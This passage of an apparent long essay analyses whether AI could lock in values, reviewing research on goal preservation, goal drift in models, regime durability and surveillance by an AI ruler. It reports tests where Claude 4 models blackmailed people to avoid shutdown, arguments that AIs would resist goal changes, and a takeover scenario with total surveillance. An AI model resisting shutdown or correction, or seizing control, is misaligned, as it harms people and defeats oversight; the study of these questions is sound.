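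A more extreme institution could stop all philosophical inquiry, both its own and, if it had the power, everyone else's. Its values might then survive even if they were incoherent, because nobody would examine them closely enough to notice. Stopping technological progress as well would prevent most new cases from reaching the judges, but it could also leave the institution stuck on Earth when the ageing Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. In the example, refusing to consider the asteroid machine would avoid an awkward question about the ban, but there would be no machine when an asteroid came.

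In an institution that keeps learning, the original judge needs longer and longer briefings to understand a case as the world changes. After enough briefings, it has learned almost as much as the experienced AIs it is supposed to check, and its goals have had almost as many opportunities to drift.

The judge may also fall behind in ability. Tomasik doubts that human overseers could form sensible opinions about a galaxy-wide network of AIs that know vastly more than they do. A superintelligent judge would start out far more capable than a human, but it could fall just as far behind if the AIs under it kept improving. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could stop improving its AI, or improve it in small steps and have several testers check each slightly stronger system. The first option gives up progress, and the second depends on the testers catching every important change.

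If every AI interpreted the constitution for itself, different branches of the institution might slowly begin to disagree, and perhaps to fight. Central judges would prevent this, but a single faulty judge could mislead the whole institution. Having several judges settle their disagreements before announcing a ruling could reduce that risk, though it would help less if they were all copies of the same faulty mind.

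A ruler without rivals could accept these drawbacks more easily than one of several competing powers. Tomasik points out that competition could push AIs to improve themselves quickly, even if this made their goals less stable. He adds that computer systems are much easier to change than human brains, so without a vigorous effort to preserve goals, AI could make values drift faster than they do now.

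Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. Tomasik leans toward thinking that preserving goals is pretty hard, but allows that clever solutions may exist. They disagree partly because Tomasik also considers a society of many interacting AIs with no common goal, which is harder to keep stable than one institution. Finnveden and colleagues' estimate seems reasonable for a dominant ruler that is willing to stop asking difficult questions, but less convincing for one that wants to keep learning indefinitely without ever changing its mind about what matters.

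The methods could also seriously harm the minds they are used on. Waking a person to answer one question and then erasing everything they had experienced since waking would raise severe ethical problems, and AIs may matter morally too. Tests of a digital person's motives could be worse. To illustrate how much such tests could reveal, Finnveden and colleagues imagine holding thousands of conversations with copies of the person, some under high stress or on drugs, and leaving other copies in artificial surroundings for years. They think it may be possible to design AIs that such treatment wouldn't harm. If not, a ruler whose values included kindness to all minds would have to give up some safeguards that a crueller ruler could use.

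## Whether an AI made by training has goals that stay fixed

Error correction, resets and panels of judges can preserve an AI's goals only if it has definite goals. The developers of an AI made by training have to infer its goals, if it has any, from its behaviour.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal-directed AI would try to keep its goals from changing unless its designers prevented this. He imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who alters it so that it enjoys burning them. The agent would be happy with its new goal after the change. But if it can see the change coming while it still loves books, it will consider the change a disaster and so have a reason to resist it.

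The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants people to revere a religion or one that wants to make paperclips. Bostrom calls this aim goal-content integrity. He counts it as an instrumental goal, one that an agent adopts because it helps achieve its other goals. If the argument is right, a superintelligence would try to make premise 3 true whatever its values were, and whether or not anyone else wanted them to last.

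Omohundro and Bostrom both described exceptions, in which an agent would have reason to change its goals. It might have goals about its own goals, like a person who wants to become less selfish. It might also gain from a change that others could see. A desire for revenge would make it more dangerous to attack, and a hatred of breaking promises would help it get treaties. But such visible changes help only an AI with rivals or partners, so a ruler of the whole world would have less reason to make them.

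The argument assumes that the agent's goals are coherent. If an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it has no consistent standard for judging whether a change to its goals is a loss. The argument also assumes that the agent can foresee how its goals will change. An AI might refuse an obvious rewrite of its goals but fail to notice a shift caused by thousands of small updates, each of which looked like ordinary learning.

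Finally, the AI has to be able to build a successor that shares its goals. An AI made by training that wanted a smarter successor would presumably have to train one, and would then face the same alignment problem its makers faced. It could copy itself exactly, but the copy would be no smarter. It might therefore put off building anything smarter until it knew how to pass on its goals.

### When a goal stops referring to anything

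Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper, "Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems", describes a problem that could arise even for a skilled agent with a strong motive to keep its goals. An agent's goals may refer to things in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model that lacks those things, its goals are no longer defined.

Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. Suppose an AI believes this and has the goal of removing phlogiston from the air, but then learns from modern chemistry that phlogiston doesn't exist. It might conclude that it has already achieved its goal and do nothing. Or it might notice that what the old chemists called air without phlogiston was oxygen, and start filling the atmosphere with oxygen. Its motive to preserve its goal doesn't help it choose, because either policy could count as pursuing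 that goal.

De Blanc tentatively proposed translating the goal by matching states in the new model to the states in the old one that behave most like them. But several translations may fit about equally well, which makes the choice between them partly arbitrary.

A ruling superintelligence might go through most of its ontological crises early. It would start out knowing modern physics, and it might have few fundamental discoveries left to make once it had invented every major technology. In that case, the crises would affect which values it ended up with more than how long it kept those values. But it might never finish revising concepts like "person" or "consent", which physics doesn't settle.

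### Long-lived things that change anyway

Robin Hanson objects that many things last a long time without keeping their values. In his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal. People's values change during their lives. Software can be copied forever, but it changes and "consistently rots".

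One reply is that these changes have particular causes, many of which a designer could remove. A commenter on Hanson's review noted that firms decline partly because founders leave and trade secrets get lost or diluted. An AI founder wouldn't have to leave. Nations change partly because each generation dies and the next grows up with somewhat different values, and partly because they compete with other nations. MacAskill argues that if one value system dominated the world, there would be no competition to change its values. Individuals change as they age and because they want to fit in.

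Software is an odd example, because a program's text doesn't decay. It "rots" when the operating systems, file formats and other programs around it change until it no longer works, and people then rewrite it. A world ruler could keep an old program running on the hardware it was written for.

The reply is sound but doesn't cover changes that come from learning or argument. It also assumes a designer who can inspect a mind and remove the parts that cause drift, and nobody designs the internals of an AI made by training. Training on human writing may well give the AI some human habits, including a tendency to give in to social pressure. Developers would need good control over trained behaviour to remove them.

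### Values mixed with knowledge

Hanson has doubts about separate value modules. Heylighen (2026) goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that no intelligent system could separate its values from its knowledge.

His argument starts from the number of things an agent could do. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, far too many for any computer to examine. The real world offers many more possibilities than chess, so an intelligent agent has to ignore almost everything except what is relevant, which depends on what the agent values. Its values therefore affect, from the beginning, what it notices and learns.

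Heylighen adds that evolution gave animals many partial measures of value rather than a single one. Hunger, fear and curiosity, for example, take over in different circumstances and keep one another in check. On his account, language models absorb a similar mixture from human writing and so have no overriding goal. He therefore thinks the usual argument that an AI will seek power and protect itself doesn't apply to them.

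Chess itself suggests a reply. Chess programs have only one goal, which is to win, and they play far better than people while examining a tiny fraction of the possible games. Their judgement of a position does combine knowledge of chess with the value of winning, much as Heylighen says, but the goal never changes. An AI can therefore have a fixed goal even if its values and knowledge are thoroughly mixed. The mixing makes the goal hard to find and protect, especially if the system keeps learning. (Heylighen would say that chess is a closed world with simple rules, and that rigid goals work badly outside such worlds.)

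A mind with many competing values could also be stable. It might act very differently in a famine than in a time of plenty while its mix of values stayed the same. Heylighen's argument is therefore stronger against an AI that pursues only one goal than against one that keeps the same mix of competing values for a very long time.

### Whether models' preferences are consistent

Researchers have begun to measure how coherent trained models are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any preference for one letter.

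They then checked whether a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the model values it, could predict the choices. Because models don't always give the same answer, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utility of *x* is 1 higher and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

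This formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones, and larger models also had fewer circular preferences. Random choices would make a quarter of all sets of three outcomes circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were. When the researchers instead asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time.

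Mazeika and colleagues also tested something close to Omohundro's argument. They described futures in which a model's preferences had reversed, and measured how the model ranked them. The larger the model, the more it disfavoured reversals of its strongest preferences. They point out that this doesn't show today's models actively resist such changes.

These results support the assumption of coherent goals, at least for stated preferences. But a one-letter answer to a hypothetical question has no consequences for the model, and a model might answer consistently because it has learned which outcomes people usually rate more highly. The tests also don't show whether a model would give the same answers after a year of further learning.

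Models look less coherent when they have to do longer pieces of work. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split their mistakes into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. They call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". A high share suggests that the model isn't steadily pursuing some other goal when it goes wrong.

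The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but often less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The larger models still made fewer mistakes overall, so a larger share of error from variance doesn't mean that they behaved more randomly.

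Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail more often in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing the wrong goal. That would make lock-in harder, because a superintelligence would have to pursue the same ends through very long chains of decisions.

But Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging the answers from several attempts is a partial remedy. Averaging *E* attempts divides the variance by *E* and doesn't change the bias. If a model's squared bias is 1 and its variance is 3, variance makes up 75% of its error. Averaging 16 attempts cuts the variance to about 0.19, or 16% of the remaining error. They note that this is often impractical in the real world, where an AI can't undo an action and try again. A ruler with many copies of itself could still compare their plans before acting. This would leave the bias that all the copies share, which could be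 a goal.

The results of the two studies are compatible. Large models rank outcomes fairly consistently, but they are unreliable at carrying out a long series of actions based on those rankings.

### Drift during a task

An AI can also start with a clear goal and gradually stop pursuing it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The model then received news and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The drift score measured how far the share of money invested in line with the model's goal fell below its level without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, would give a score of 0.2.

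All four models drifted when the instructions simply stated the goal. Models told to maximise profits scored from 0.51 to 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored from 0.25 to 0.37. Emphatic instructions to ignore everything else nearly eliminated this drift. The pressure worked best when it appealed to things the models had been trained to care about, such as helping pension funds.

In a harder test, the models had instructions to pursue profit temporarily, as a means of reducing emissions later, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to buying low-emission stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps, although in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell the stocks it already had. Drift in this test resembles a common worry about AI, that a system that first wants something like money or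 power only as a means will come to value it for its own sake.

Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the record of the temporary phase. Replacing the record with meaningless filler of the same length usually produced much less drift, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. Replacing it with examples of the model replying in nonsense did produce drift. The researchers suggest that models tend to continue whatever pattern of behaviour is in their own history, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

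Newer models did better on the same simulation. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when they let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it had drifted, then gave its record to newer models to take over, several continued the drift. Some recognised the correct goal but didn't fully pursue it. In the longest version of the test, which included a change of goal, the models often invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered in that version.

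In another experiment, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps and then quietly changed its instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. Following old patterns can therefore make an AI's behaviour either more or less stable. In a ruling institution, the same habit could preserve an old policy for a long time or pass one AI's mistake on to all its successors. Resetting the AIs would help only if their briefings left out the misleading part of the record.

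The large improvement between the two studies came in about a year and shows that longer tasks don't inevitably produce drift. But the studies tested how well a model sticks to an instruction, not whether it keeps the goals it acquired in training, which a ruling AI would depend on. The runs were also very short compared with a million years. If an AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanent drift on each long task, an experiment with a few hundred runs would be unlikely to detect it, but the AI would probably drift within its first thousand tasks.

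### Whether trained values carry over to new situations

A ruling AI would constantly face situations unlike those in its training. Anthropic saw a small-scale version of this problem in its Claude 4 models. In tests with fictional scenarios, a model might learn that someone was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The models sometimes resorted to blackmail.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this mostly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the tests the model used tools and acted on its own. They think the model fell back on what it had learned from earlier text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. One sign of this is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

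They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
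| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice was about a twenty-eighth as long as the largest set of examples and looked much less like the tests, but it worked just as well. It also led to better behaviour on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas similar to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later models.

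In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Developers can therefore influence a model's values in ways that carry over to new situations and persist through at least some further training.

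Their influence is still limited. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed. They can't rule out dangerous behaviour in situations they haven't tested, and they say that aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues showed that two models could go through identical alignment training and still adopt different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. This gives developers another tool, but it also means the final stage of training doesn't determine a model's values by itself.

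*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes their goals harder to identify, so the team is working on ways to read a model's internal activity directly.

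These findings count against Heylighen's argument that language models give ethical answers by default because the texts they learn from generally condemn wrongdoing. Those texts also contain many stories about AIs that do terrible things to avoid being shut down, and Claude seems to have learned from the stories as well as the condemnation. But the findings don't show that the models had a fixed desire to survive. A change of name altered how often they misbehaved, and a modest amount of training nearly stopped it, which suggests that the misbehavior was more a habit that depended on context than a goal the models were protecting.

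### Values nobody chose, or none that last

If developers can't reliably choose an AI's goals, the AI might end up with stable goals that nobody chose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describing modern AI as "grown, not crafted". They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar contained energy. People then invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Training might similarly reward an AI for helping people but leave it wanting something only loosely connected to helping them. If the AI then took over and protected its goals as Omohundro expected, it could lock the future into values that no person has ever held.

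Alternatively, training may not produce stable goals at all. An AI could be capable enough to take over but pursue different things in different contexts, or change its goals as it learned. Premise 3 would then be false, and the takeover would not lock in any particular set of values.

Current models are closer to this second description. Their behaviour depends on their instructions, their history and the name they are given, and developers can change their values with more training. That doesn't tell us much about a superintelligence, because newer models already drift less than older ones, and larger models have more consistent preferences.

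In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moved step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. If real AI developed in the same way, developers might be able to correct its goals before it could pursue any goal steadily. But in this experiment the training target was exactly what the researchers wanted. They worry that if the target were badly chosen, AI would learn it better and pursue it more reliably as it improved, even though it was the wrong target.

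An AI's values might also drift for a time and then become fixed. If a ruling AI's goals keep drifting, and each century there is a 1% chance that it arrives at goals it is both willing and able to protect permanently, the chance that it would still be drifting after 100,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The 1% is invented, and the result depends on the protection being perfect. If the AI also had a 1% chance per century of losing its protected goals, it would alternate between fixed and drifting goals forever. If its values did become permanent, they would depend partly on chance, and the AI's makers might have had very little influence on them.

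If a ruling AI's values drifted, people wouldn't necessarily get another chance to govern themselves. The AI could repeatedly change its mind about what to do with the world's resources without ever wanting to give any of them back. Under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, human disempowerment could then be locked in even though the AI's values were not.

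## Whether a ruling system could survive revolt, disaster and new technology

An AI that ruled Earth and kept its goals could still lose power, as past rulers who wanted lasting influence have done. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every god except Aten, the sun disc, and gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egyptians gradually returned to their old religion and demolished many of the monuments. The Nazis claimed their Reich would last a thousand years, but it lasted twelve. Premise 4 is that an AI ruler would keep power far longer, so it matters why the earlier rulers failed.

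### Why past regimes ended

Foreigners ended some ruling systems. Germany lost a world war, and the Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their local allies defeated it. Outsiders can also change a country without conquering it. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

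Other regimes changed when a leader died. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and China began moving toward a market economy after Mao's. In extracts from a book chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes could last much longer if they solved the problem of succession. But while freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to foreign influences or fall behind its rivals. Caplan therefore sees great danger both in technology that helps with succession and in movement toward world government.

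The evidence on how much leaders' deaths matter is mixed. Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, estimated that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years, because most lose power in other ways. (Ageing may matter more now than it used to. Nyrup finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950.)

Most autocratic regimes survive a leader's natural death in office. *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority, 2016), by the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, covers all 79 autocrats who died this way between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in power a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. When leaders left in other ways, the figures were 43% and 32%. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the other ways include coups and revolts, whose organizers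 often want to end the regime.

This doesn't refute Caplan, because a regime can survive while its values change. The Soviet and Chinese Communist parties stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, but they governed very differently. A ruler who never died might therefore extend a regime's rule only a little while preserving its values for much longer, which matters more for lock-in.

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) classified how more than 1,900 regimes since 1789 ended. The natural death of a leader was one of the rarest causes. The most common were coups and changes that the rulers themselves directed, such as turning a monarchy into a republic. An army of loyal robots could prevent a coup, but it would not stop a ruler from choosing to change the system. Only stable goals could prevent that, so premise 4 can't make up for a failure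 of premise 3.

New technology has also changed which values succeed. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread.

The end of a regime often doesn't free the people living under it. Geddes, Wright and Frantz report in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another. If an AI ruler fell, another AI with different values might replace it.

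### What would be different for an AI

Once an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no foreign armies to invade it and no freer country for its subjects to envy, with the possible exception of alien civilisations. It wouldn't age, and if it kept copies of itself in many places, no single accident or assassination could remove it. Its soldiers and officials would share its goals, like the copies of Stalin in MacAskill's example, so they would have no reason to stage a coup.

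Ordinary people would also have little power to resist by refusing to work. Human rulers need people to grow food, run power stations and collect taxes, so a general strike can bring them down. An AI ruler could have other AIs do everything it needed, and people could then threaten it only by attacking it.

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that the subjects of a dictatorship after AGI would probably support it rather than revolt, because the regime would have designed them to. Most of them would be AIs, and the regime might also be able to choose the preferences of human children. A ruler that knew its subjects would never rebel would not need to spy on them.

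New inventions would be less of a threat to a ruler that was already dominant. When several powers are about equally strong, a technology that suits one side's values can decide which of them wins. But Finnveden and colleagues think it implausible that any technology would favour particular values so strongly that a powerless group could overthrow a ruler with unlimited loyal AIs. At technological maturity, there would be no technologies left to invent that could cause large shifts in power, so this source of change would disappear.

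New technology could still force a ruler to choose between its goals, even without making its enemies stronger. Suppose an AI wants to stay in power, obey the wishes of its human population, and leave people free to form their own beliefs. If a new way of communicating leads most of them to want a different government, the AI has to give up power, ignore their wishes or interfere with their beliefs. Finnveden and colleagues mention this problem in a footnote, but it could be serious for a benevolent ruler. A ruler that cared only about power would not face it.

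### Watching everybody

The ruler would also have to stop anyone who did want to attack it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it could do so by running far more loyal AIs than there were people or disloyal AIs. In the extreme case, it could assign an AI at least as capable as a human to watch each person all the time.

They support this with 2022 computing prices. Renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour, and together they could do at least as much computing as a human brain probably does. At that price, one watcher would cost about $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's annual output at the time. The supply of chips was also only enough for a few million watchers.

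But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At those rates, it would fall a hundredfold in 8 to 26 years. The surveillance would then cost about $7 trillion a year, or 7% of the world's output in 2022. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to make computing cheaper still and the world much richer, so that even this much surveillance would use only a small part of the economy.

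No ruler would notice everything, but a serious plot usually takes many steps, and each step is a chance to detect it. To use invented numbers, suppose a plot needs ten steps and the ruler has a 90% chance of noticing each one. If those chances are independent, only one plot in 10 billion goes unnoticed. With one plot a year, the ruler would have about a 90% chance of catching every plot for a billion years. If it had only a 50% chance of noticing each step, about one plot in a thousand would succeed, and the ruler would probably fall within a few thousand years. The assumption of independence is again the weak point, since a blind spot that hides the first step may hide the other nine. But the ruler could learn from plots that nearly succeeded.

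Watching AIs is harder than watching people. A loyal AI might see everything a more capable AI did and still not understand what the other was planning. The ruler would therefore have to keep its own AIs at least as capable as any others, perhaps by banning better ones.

Finnveden and colleagues suspect that a ruler could manage with much less surveillance than this. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival military power. Any civilisation that wants to survive may have to control the most destructive weapons anyway, so lock-in wouldn't necessarily require much more surveillance. The ruler would also have to stop people from leaving for parts of space it didn't control, where they could build a civilisation strong enough to threaten it. This might be unnecessary if the ruler had already claimed all the space anyone could reach.

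A ruling system enforced by loyal AIs could probably let people say what they liked, except for arguments that could change the AIs' goals. Human dictators censor ideas partly because their soldiers might come to believe them, and loyal AIs wouldn't. A ruling system that relied on less capable but more stable AI might also have to suppress research into better systems.

Finnveden and colleagues say they are most uncertain here about cyberattacks. To destroy a physical system with copies all over the world, an attacker has to strike everywhere at once. But if all the copies run the same software, one flaw could expose them all. Centralised power might make this worse, because a hack that would do only local damage if there were many independent systems could spread everywhere if there were only one. A ruler could use several kinds of software, but it would then have to make sure they all kept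 the same goals.

### Natural disasters

A large enough asteroid impact or volcanic eruption threatens humanity mainly because its dust could block sunlight for years, killing plants and then the animals that depend on them. An AI civilisation could get through those years on nuclear power or stored energy. Diseases wouldn't infect it, and error correction would make harmful programs very unlikely to evolve by accident the way biological viruses do.

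A large enough object hitting the Earth could melt its surface, and no stockpile would protect against that. But even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit the Earth in the past 100 million years, did most of its worldwide damage through the atmosphere. Much larger asteroids are much rarer, and an advanced civilisation could probably deflect them. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an AI civilisation on Earth should last for at least millions of years. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years.

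### The arithmetic of permanence

Over such long periods, even tiny risks add up. If a ruler has the same chance *h* of falling each year, its chance of lasting *T* years is

(1 − h)ᵀ ≈ e⁻ʰᵀ.

If a ruling system has the same risk of collapse every year, *h*, then it has at least a 50% chance of lasting a billion years only if *h* is no more than ln 2 / 10⁹, or about 7 in 10 billion.

Toby Ord's estimate of natural risk illustrates how demanding this is. He estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a natural disaster would cause human extinction or permanent collapse this century, or one in a million per year. The table shows what would happen if that risk stayed constant.

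| Time | Highest yearly risk that leaves a 50% chance of survival | Chance of survival at Ord's natural risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 7 in 10,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 million years | 7 in 10 million | 37% |
| 1 billion years | 7 in 10 billion | practically none |
| 1 trillion years | 7 in 10 trillion | practically none |

To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, an AI civilisation would need a total risk about 1,400 times lower than Ord's estimate of the risk humanity faces from natural dangers alone. The case for very long lock-in therefore depends on AI being far hardier than people. Nuclear power and backup copies give good reason to expect AI to be hardier, but they don't show that the difference is so large.

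Ord's estimate for all causes is much higher, at about one in six this century. Jebari and Adler (2025) calculate in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that if this risk stayed constant, the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years would be 84%. Many writers on extinction expect the risk to become very low after a few dangerous centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that hardly anyone gives an argument for this remarkable claim.

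Jebari and Adler argue that the risk of catastrophe will fall because they predict some form of world governance, which would make war between great powers less likely and end the arms races that lead countries to neglect safety. A single AI ruler would bring some of the same benefits. If an AI had taken over, the danger that Ord considers largest, AI itself, would also have already happened. But Jebari and Adler say it is hard to predict how far governance would reduce the risk, and they don't expect it to reach zero. The governance they predict could also be a voluntary union of states, which would avoid some of the dangers of relying on one ruler.

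Uncertainty about the yearly risk makes very long survival more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI ruler is practically invulnerable and a 50% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling each year. The ruler has about a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, because in half of the cases it faces practically no risk. If it instead faced the average risk of one in 2,000 every year, it would almost certainly fall in that time. Finnveden and colleagues give at least a 20% probability that a society could be stable for trillions of years. Their estimate depends mostly on whether such invulnerability is possible, so they don't have to claim to have measured a yearly risk of less than one in a trillion.

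### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler wouldn't have to be this secure from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to find ways to stay for another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine added more than a year to their life expectancy each year.

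If the first period lasts ten years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, the total after *n* periods is 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years, which passes a billion in the 27th period. The table shows how likely the ruler is to survive all 27, using invented risks that start at 5% for the first period.

| How the risk changes | Chance of surviving all 27 periods |
|---|---|
| The yearly risk never falls | practically none |
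| The risk per period stays at 5% | 25% |
| The risk per period halves each time | 90% |

In the first row, the ruler has less than a 1% chance of lasting even a thousand years. The second row already assumes great progress. Each period is twice as long as the one before, so the yearly risk has to halve each time to keep the risk per period at 5%. By the last period, the yearly risk is less than one in 10 billion. In the third row, most of the danger comes in the first century or so, and a ruler that survives it is fairly safe.

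There are reasons to expect rulers to start seeking lasting stability. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AGI could speed up technology and politics so much that human leaders would face a great deal of turmoil in a single year. Leaders who only wanted to live out their lives safely might therefore have to make the world unusually stable. Once they had set up measures such as continuous checks on important AI systems, making the world even more stable might take little extra effort. They also wouldn't have to decide at the start which values to preserve.

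History gives less support to the idea that states become safer as they age. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* describes a study of 324 premodern states over five thousand years, in which the risk of a state ending rose steeply for its first two centuries and then levelled off. To last indefinitely, a state would need that risk to keep falling, because a constant yearly risk eventually ends almost every state. But those states could not redesign their officials or keep backup copies of their founders, so their record is weak evidence about an AI that could.

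### Whether the changes could stop

A long period of change doesn't prove that change will go on forever, so even if everything in history has eventually changed, an AI regime might not. MacAskill compares this to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always settles in one slot.

The comparison with a roulette ball shows only that history could settle down. The ball stops because friction slows it, so the argument depends on something that would slow history. MacAskill argues that the main causes of past change, such as death, competition and new technology, could all end. He also expects better forecasting to prevent many of the mistakes through which rulers lose power. This is a good answer for the known causes of change, but a system unlike any earlier state could also fail in new ways, such as through a worldwide software fault.

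Undiscovered physics could also threaten a ruling system. People have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred of its more than 13 billion years, and Finnveden and colleagues are not very confident about what it will do over the next trillion. They also mention that a physics experiment might accidentally trigger vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. They think a ruler could avoid such experiments without giving up much. If the universe itself were unstable, though, the same event would eventually destroy every backup copy.

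The most dangerous time may come before technological maturity. Until then, a ruler has to survive each powerful new invention, any of which might help a rebel or expose a flaw in the ruler's design. It could avoid this by banning research, but would then know less about the dangers it faced. If AI made progress very fast, the dangerous period might be short, but it would still include just as many inventions.

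The ruler might also find it hard to tell when the danger had passed. A thousand years without a serious threat would be good evidence that the yearly risk was below about 3 in 1,000, since any higher risk would give less than a 5% chance of such a long quiet period. But those years would hardly help the ruler distinguish a yearly risk of one in a million from one in 10 billion. It would almost certainly fall within a billion years if the risk were one in a million, but would have about a 90% chance of surviving that long if it were one in 10 billion.

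## How much of the universe could be reached from Earth

A ruler that was secure on Earth could begin sending machines into space. Premise 5 requires it to reach most of what anyone from Earth could reach. The reachable region is finite even if the universe is infinite, because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies away too fast for anything to catch them.

### Why the reachable universe has an edge

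Galaxies far from each other are moving apart because the space between them is growing. According to the standard model of cosmology, distances between them will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they did so from now on, a light signal sent from Earth today would cover 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years, measured on a map of where galaxies are today. In the next 12 billion years it would cover half as much of the map, because galaxies would be twice as far apart, and the distance covered would halve again in each later period of 12 billion years. The total would never exceed 17.3 billion light years.

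Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that nothing leaving Earth today can ever reach a galaxy that is currently more than 16.5 billion light years away. This limit would be slightly larger if space were already expanding at the slower percentage rate it will have later.

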